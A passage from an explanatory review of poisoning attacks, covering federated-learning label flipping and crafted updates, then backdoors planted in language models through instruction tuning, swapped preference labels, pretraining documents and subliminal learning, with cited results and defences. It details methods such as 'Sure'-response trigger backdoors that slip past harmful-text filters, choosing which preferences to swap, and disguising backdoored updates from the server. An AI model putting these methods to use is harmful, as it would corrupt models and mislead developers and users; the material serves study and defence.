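| Images of tumour tissue | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% |

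Crafted updates did more damage than flipped labels in all six rows. Flipped labels had little or no effect in three rows, but they more than doubled the error rate on tissue images with the trimmed mean. Their effect on MNIST with the median disappeared when the server kept the best global model from the whole run instead of the last one, but crafted updates still nearly doubled the error rate, from 6% to 11%.

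### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that experiments in which an attacker controls a fifth of the clients reveal little about real systems. For Gboard, that would mean controlling about 200 million phones. Breaking into phones deeply enough to change the model updates they send is expensive, so they put the realistic maximum at 0.01% of clients. They set it at 0.1% for poisoning the data on a phone, which is easier. They based these percentages on surveys and discussions with experts, not on a count of compromised phones.

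With those shares and plain averaging, they reported the following accuracies in the introduction to their paper:

| Dataset | No attack | Flipped labels, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

On these figures, crafted updates reduce accuracy more than flipped labels do, even with a tenth as many malicious clients. But the results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points for flipped labels and two for crafted updates, which would make label flipping the more damaging attack there.

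The attacks were scored by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, which also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. A crafted update can wreck the model as soon as the server picks a compromised client, but the score still reflects the good rounds before that. The operator of a real system would get that accuracy only by keeping old versions of the model and noticing that the newest one is broken.

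Their result for size limits is more convincing. With a size limit, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point at the realistic shares, and slower, more elaborate rules did no better. However, all these experiments tested attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show that a size limit stops a backdoor.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning unlikely in federated learning among a few dozen banks or hospitals, because the participants have contracts with each other and professionally managed software. A customer or patient could still feed bad data to an honest bank or hospital, but they found label flipping by such people completely ineffective, even with plain averaging. If the institution checks its labels, an outsider would need a clean-label attack, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left for future work.

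Researchers were still making similar judgements in 2026. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic, and adds that a lone client's backdoor may fade over later rounds. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that averaging can leave mislabelled data with little effect.

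### Can poisoned data imitate any update?

Anything a client can achieve by poisoning its data, it can also achieve by sending the same update directly. Whether the reverse holds is disputed. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that it does under certain conditions. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for participants who may send anything at all.)

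In personalised federated learning, each user has a local model, and a penalty ties it to a shared global model. With the penalty λ‖ρ − θ‖², where ρ is the global model and θ a user's local model, the global model is the average of the local ones. Suppose the model has one parameter, ten honest users have enough data to fix theirs at 0, and an attacker wants the global value to be 1. The attacker's local value then has to be 11. An update poisoner can report that value directly. A data poisoner can invent examples that a model with the value 11 fits perfectly, add enough of them, and train honestly.

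The proof follows the same steps, turning an attack on the updates into a local model with the same effect, then generating random inputs and labeling them with that model. It requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The attacker's updates must also converge, and a user with enough data must be able to recover any model they want.

In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest users had 60,000 images between them, and the attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up. Two thousand poisoned images were enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues generated these images rather than putting false labels on ordinary digits. They used patterns close to the boundary between classes, where a label reveals the most about the attacker's model, and let the pixel values go outside the normal range. The attack took significantly more images when they kept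 the values within that range.

The theorem doesn't cover a whole deep network, whose loss isn't convex. It applies to the last layer if the others are fixed and the attacker can produce inputs with any chosen features. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the two kinds of attack as equivalent without mentioning these conditions, which makes the result sound much broader than it is.

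Limiting the size of updates still helps when poisoned data can reproduce any update the system allows, because the limit then restricts both attacks. If the penalty is the plain distance λ‖ρ − θ‖ instead of its square, no user can pull on the global model with a force greater than λ. On MNIST, the update attack that worked against the squared penalty failed against the plain distance.

### Why flipped labels are weaker

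An attacker who can only change labels can't invent inputs. In the linear model used earlier to explain FLIP, the label affects only the factor that multiplies each picture. That factor lies between −1 and 1, so the picture limits how large the gradient can be. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, in networks generally, some parts can produce only certain gradients, such as 0 or 1, while a client that writes its own update can put any number there.

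Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, built their theory on this limit. Their example is an email system whose users mark spam as legitimate. For a simple classifier with K classes and inputs that are never negative, they proved that the gradient from a client with flipped labels differs from the honest average by at most

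A ≤ 2√K · (the length of the average input, for the client where this is largest)

They couldn't prove such a limit for neural networks, but they measured the difference during training and found that it stayed bounded.

Let δ be the share of malicious clients and ξ the largest difference between one honest client's gradient and the honest average. Leaving out constants, the error that remains after long training is

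δ²A² for plain averaging

δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean

When clients have very different data, A and ξ are about the same size, and plain averaging has the smaller error. The divisor in the trimmed mean's error hardly matters when 10% of clients are malicious, but it raises that error 25-fold at 40%. Peng and colleagues also proved that no rule can achieve an error below δ²ξ² in this situation, up to a constant factor, without information about which clients are malicious.

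A robust rule can do harm when, for example, ten clients each have pictures of one class and only one has dogs. For a parameter that raises the "dog" score, that client sends +8 and the eight other honest clients send −1 each, so the honest average is 0. The tenth client is malicious. It has flipped labels between two other classes and also sends −1, which makes the plain average −0.1. The trimmed mean removes the +8 and one of the −1s, leaving −1, so the model learns nothing from the only client with dogs. If the malicious client had labelled its pictures "dog" and sent +8, trimming would have helped by reducing the average from 0.8 to 0.125. But flipping one class into another affects few classes this way, while trimming can damage all of them.

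One of the ten clients in the experiments was malicious. When all clients had similar data, plain averaging was clearly the least accurate method for the simple classifier on MNIST. When each client had data from only one class, every method did worse, but plain averaging did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a neural network trained with the trimmed mean failed. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies the same question for networks of clients without a central server.

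The two theories don't contradict each other, because they give the attacker different powers:

| | Farhadkhani and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Inputs and labels | Labels only |
| Amount of data | As much as the attack needs | The same as every other client |
| Influence of one malicious client | Unlimited under the squared penalty | Limited by its inputs |
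| Type of model | Convex, with a personal version for each user | One shared model, including neural networks in the experiments |

If A can grow without limit, Peng and colleagues' bound for plain averaging is useless, and the server needs a robust rule or a limit on update size. A server can't normally tell which kind of attacker it faces, so plain averaging is reasonable only if something else, such as hardware that certifies the training software, prevents clients from sending arbitrary updates.

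*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds a further difference, in how well the trained model generalises to new data. It studies stability, the most that replacing one honest training example can change the trained model's loss on any input. With n clients, f of them malicious, and m examples per client, the bound for poisoned data and a convex loss is

2γC²T · ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) )

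where γ is the step size, T the number of steps and C the largest gradient any example can produce. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and 500 examples each, the first fraction is 0.25 and the second 0.000025, so nearly all of the permitted instability comes from the malicious clients. The paper proves that no bound this low holds for clients that send arbitrary updates. Poisoned data still has to pass through the loss function, which limits its gradients.

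### Telling an attacker from an unusual client

Tolpegin and colleagues propose a way to find clients that flip labels. The server takes the part of each client's update that feeds the "dog" output, reduces it to two numbers and plots them. Clients that had relabelled dogs as cats formed a separate cluster, even when only one client in 50 was malicious. *PoiCGAN* (2026) also notes that flipped labels make a malicious client's model behave in obviously abnormal ways.

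But Tolpegin and colleagues had given every client a random share of the same data, whereas real clients have different data. An honest client who has cats but no dog will send updates that raise the "cat" score and lower the "dog" score, much like the updates of someone who labels dogs as cats. Peng and colleagues tested LFighter, a defence that also looks for clusters of suspicious gradients. It worked well when clients had similar data and got worse as their data diverged. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, greater differences between clients generally raised the error rate under both flipped labels and crafted updates, though the error rate also rose without any attack.

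An update poisoner can exploit this variety deliberately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the malicious model to minimise

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

where L_class covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and L_anomaly measures how unusual the update would look to the server. Because honest updates were already widely scattered, the attacker could find a backdoored model that didn't stand out. A client that only flips labels can't add the second term, since it doesn't control the loss function. It can make its update less conspicuous only by flipping fewer labels, which also weakens the attack.

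Testing the global model on trusted data avoids the problem of judging individual clients, and it would reveal that the model no longer recognises dogs. It is less useful for detecting a small loss of accuracy because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose model reaches 80% may never learn that it could have reached 85%. It would also miss a backdoor, as would any test on clean images.

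Differences between clients' data can also make a backdoor last longer. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the striped-wall backdoor outperformed the green-car one, probably because other clients' pictures looked more like green cars and so overwrote that backdoor sooner. An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that is rare in other clients' data.

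## What counts as label control when training language models?

A photograph of a truck labeled "bird" is clearly mislabeled. Most of the text that language models learn from has no such label, and there are often many good ways to continue it, so what an attacker has to falsify depends on the stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to continue ordinary documents, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate written responses to requests. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers also still train language models as text classifiers.

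| Training | What takes the label's place | When is it clearly wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | The category | When it names the wrong category |
| Instruction tuning | The written response | When it is false, harmful or off the subject, though many different responses can be acceptable |
| Preference training | The choice between two answers | When the worse answer wins, though honest people often disagree |
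| Pretraining | Nothing separate | There is no label to check |

The distinction between dirty and clean labels is as sharp in text classification as it is for images. One of Kirci and Gursoy's triggers was a Biblical writing style, so a correctly labelled film review could carry the trigger without containing any odd word. The distinction is also fairly clear for models that describe pictures, because a reader can compare the description with the picture.

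### Instruction tuning with wrong and correct responses

A developer can turn a classification task into instruction-tuning data by asking whether a film review is positive and giving the class label, "positive", as the response. The dirty-label attack in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), for example, inserts trigger phrases into 3% of the examples and changes their responses to the target class.

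In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared wrong and correct responses directly. They fine-tuned language models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 examples each, and spread the poison over five of them. The attacker wanted the model to judge any text that mentioned the trigger, "James Bond", as positive. They tested the models on negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data.

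| Poisoned examples | Responses | Negative texts judged positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wrong | 92.8% |
| 100 | Correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | Correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | Correct | 77.6% |

Four times as many poisoned examples with correct responses still had less effect than 100 with wrong responses. But the gap may be smaller than it appears in the table, because in a separate comparison in the same paper, 100 wrong responses misled the models only about 70% of the time. Different model sizes or random variation in training could explain why the two results differ.

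To choose their examples, Wan and colleagues started from a simple model that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If the trigger appears x times in a text labelled "positive", the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

−x·(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model already gives to "positive". This is the push from the earlier bird example, multiplied by the number of times the trigger appears. They therefore looked for texts that repeated the trigger and that a surrogate model considered negative. With correct labels, this mostly produced mildly positive reviews. The search also turned up many reviews whose original labels were wrong, which they removed by hand.

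Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 correct responses, the attack succeeded only 24.8% of the time on a model with 770 million parameters.

Wan and colleagues also tested a high-loss filter against the wrong responses. After two passes through the data, deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest cut the attack's success rate to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3%. After six passes, removing half of the poisoned examples required deleting 53.2% of the data, because the model had learned the wrong responses by then.

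### Responses that look acceptable

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct response, which makes "clean-label" harder to define. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the response as the label and calls an attack clean-label if the poisoned responses are meaningful and grammatical.

In one of its attacks, the poisoned responses answered ordinary questions but also mentioned McDonald's. These made up between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples. The resulting models brought up the brand unprompted, and one listed McDonald's among Sweden's most famous companies. In another attack, the responses politely refused harmless requests with plausible excuses. By perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, these refusals were slightly more fluent than the original responses (3.68 compared with 3.90, where lower is more fluent).

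A reviewer might accept any one of these responses, but the attacker still had to write them. If an honest writer answered the same questions, the brand and the needless refusals would disappear. Relabelling therefore works against this attack, but it would leave Wan and colleagues' film reviews unchanged because their labels are already correct.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) took this further with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They added a trigger word to requests that the model would normally refuse and used only the word "Sure" as the response. The training data contained no harmful answers. They also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal.

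About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make Llama models with one and eight billion parameters nearly always begin with "Sure" when the prompt contained the trigger, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. The models went on to give a harmful answer 60% to 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. GPT-3.5 also learned to begin with "Sure", but it stopped there and almost never gave a harmful answer.

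Tan and colleagues call this "benign-label" poisoning to distinguish it from attacks that leave the original response in place. A filter that searches responses for harmful text would find nothing. But a developer who wants the model to refuse such requests would consider "Sure" the wrong response, and a reviewer who also read the request should notice the error.

When Tan and colleagues used only harmless requests, for which "Sure" is merely unhelpful, the attack became much weaker. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it, and it needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn the "Sure" response reliably. The attack therefore seems to be much stronger when the responses are wrong for their requests. However, they also removed the examples of refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

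A developer could look for many unrelated requests that share the same one-word response, or for a word that keeps appearing at the end of requests. An attacker can make both patterns harder to find by using several triggers and several words of agreement. Tan and colleagues also suggest running a second safety check whenever a model begins its answer to a risky request with a word of agreement, which requires extra computation.

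### Swapping the preferred answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices to give each answer a score r, using the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

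Swapping the chosen and rejected answers acts as a label flip because it reverses the sign of the score difference in the loss. Suppose the reward model scores a harmless answer two points above a harmful one. If the annotator chose the harmless answer, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12 with respect to the gap. If the annotator chose the harmful one, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.88.

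Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a trigger word and then prefers the more harmful answer. They simulated this on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. After they poisoned 212 comparisons (0.5%), a seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall.

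The final language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, although 3% was enough for an attack on a single topic or with twice as much reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the attacker's prompts are still used, but the attacker no longer chooses or ranks the answers. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the annotators' choices.

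Checking preference labels for poisoning would be difficult, because honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Even the unpoisoned reward model's choice differed from the annotators' on 27% of test comparisons. If the rate is similar in the training data, a filter that flagged every such difference would flag about 11,500 comparisons in a search for 212 poisoned ones.

### Choosing which preferences to swap

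Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats an answer's score as

β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

where π is the probability that the model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability before preference training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same dataset and the same kind of backdoor. They first trained a model on the clean comparisons, then poisoned those where it most strongly favoured the chosen answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 with the trigger, after five passes through the data:

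| Share poisoned | Comparisons | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 40 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | about 210 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | about 430 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a carefully selected 0.5% of the training data did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. But the 0.5% figure doesn't hold equally well for every model. On Mistral, poisoning 1% instead of 0.5% nearly tripled the damage, as measured by a clean reward model.

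An attacker who swaps labels should choose the examples that the model finds easiest, because swapping those labels changes the model most, whereas an attacker who has to keep labels correct needs examples that the model finds hard. Choosing examples by score also requires a surrogate model that scores them much as the target model would. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, and the most useful comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for either model. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection method against their reward models, but it helped little.

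Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested several filters from image classification on models trained with 5% poisoned data. Neither spectral signatures nor clustering by gradient separated the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones. Deleting the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Deleting the 10% with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the poison chosen by score, but little of the poison chosen at random.

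*PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of attack, introduces poison only in preference training and keeps the earlier instruction tuning clean. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned data in both stages for simplicity, but report that the attack also works when the earlier stage is clean. Poisoning only the preference stage makes it easier to attribute an effect to the preferences. It also matches the situation of a developer who writes its own instruction data but buys comparisons from annotators or gets them from another company's model.

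### Annotators who only rank answers

An attacker needs more than label control to add a trigger to a prompt. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so one dishonest annotator could both add a trigger and falsify the ranking. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that an annotator who can only rank is the more realistic threat. Which threat a developer faces depends on whether its annotators also write the prompts.

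Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. An honest ranker will choose the harmless answer even when the prompt contains the trigger, which teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger. A dishonest ranker can't add a trigger, but could in principle use a word or topic that already appears in some prompts, as in the label-only attacks on images. They would have to rank the answers to most of the prompts containing that word or topic.

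When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped preferences without adding a trigger, they had to poison 25% of the data (about 10,600 comparisons) even with careful selection, or 50% with random selection. The backdoor took about 210 comparisons. But the attack without a trigger was also harder because it had to make the model harmful on all prompts while most of the data trained it to do the opposite. The fiftyfold difference therefore doesn't measure how much a backdoor attacker gains from writing the prompts.

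Kusaka and colleagues worked out the smallest number of label swaps that gives a reward model a chosen set of preferences. In their main analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and each comparison affects training only through the difference between its two answers' features. Suppose there is one feature, and three comparisons have differences of 1, 1 and 2. Swapping the labels on the first two has the same effect on the reward model as swapping only the third, so the attacker needs one fewer swap by choosing the third.

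With many features, the attacker looks for the smallest change ζ to the labels that satisfies

Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

Each column of Φ contains the feature differences for one comparison, θ_O describes the original labels, and θ_A describes the labels from some existing attack. The more comparisons per feature, the more swaps the attacker can usually avoid. The attack can therefore require fewer swaps when the dataset is large and the reward model is small.

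The theory assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and can change the probability of each preference gradually. A real annotator sees only part of the data and has to choose one answer or the other.

### Pretraining has no separate label

In pretraining, the loss for a document is

−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the next word or piece of a word. Each word serves as the label for the text before it and as part of the input for the text after it. Whoever writes the document therefore controls both. A web page may contain a question and a false answer, but training treats them both as text to predict. Nobody can relabel the page, so a developer who distrusts it can only edit it or leave it out.

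Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, training the larger ones on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

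Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the attacker paired harmful requests containing a trigger with harmful answers. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Rando and Tramèr had found that fine-tuning on such answers alone didn't create a backdoor that carried over to new prompts. The difference may be that Souly and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

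These results count against the idea that a huge dataset will dilute the poison, but they don't measure the value of label control. The attacker could write the poisoned documents and responses freely. Souly and colleagues didn't run a version in which the responses had to be correct, and for pretraining it isn't clear what "correct" would mean. Wan and colleagues' experiment comes much closer to measuring that value, because it changes whether the responses are correct and keeps the task and trigger the same. But it used only one size of training set, so it doesn't show whether the number of correctly labelled examples an attacker needs also stays constant as the data grow.

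The constant number may not apply to preference training either. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 3% of the data and running two rounds of reinforcement learning worked less well than poisoning 5% and running one, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total in the first case. They took this as a sign that the rate matters more than the number. But the second round repeated the same prompts, and the size of the dataset never changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number of different poisoned prompts.

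Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and made cat puns, although its training data never mentioned cats.

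Almost any number could acceptably continue such a sequence, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject any of the responses. The teacher still wrote all of them, so the setup resembles image distillation from a poisoned teacher, except that the student learns from finished text instead of probabilities. If the trait lies in the teacher's choice of numbers, having an unrelated model write new ones should remove it.

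Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers who fine-tune the whole model may be much less exposed. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models.

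The cat experiment had no trigger, and the student's new preference was part of its normal behaviour. An attacker who wanted a backdoor would also have to keep the trait hidden until the trigger appeared.
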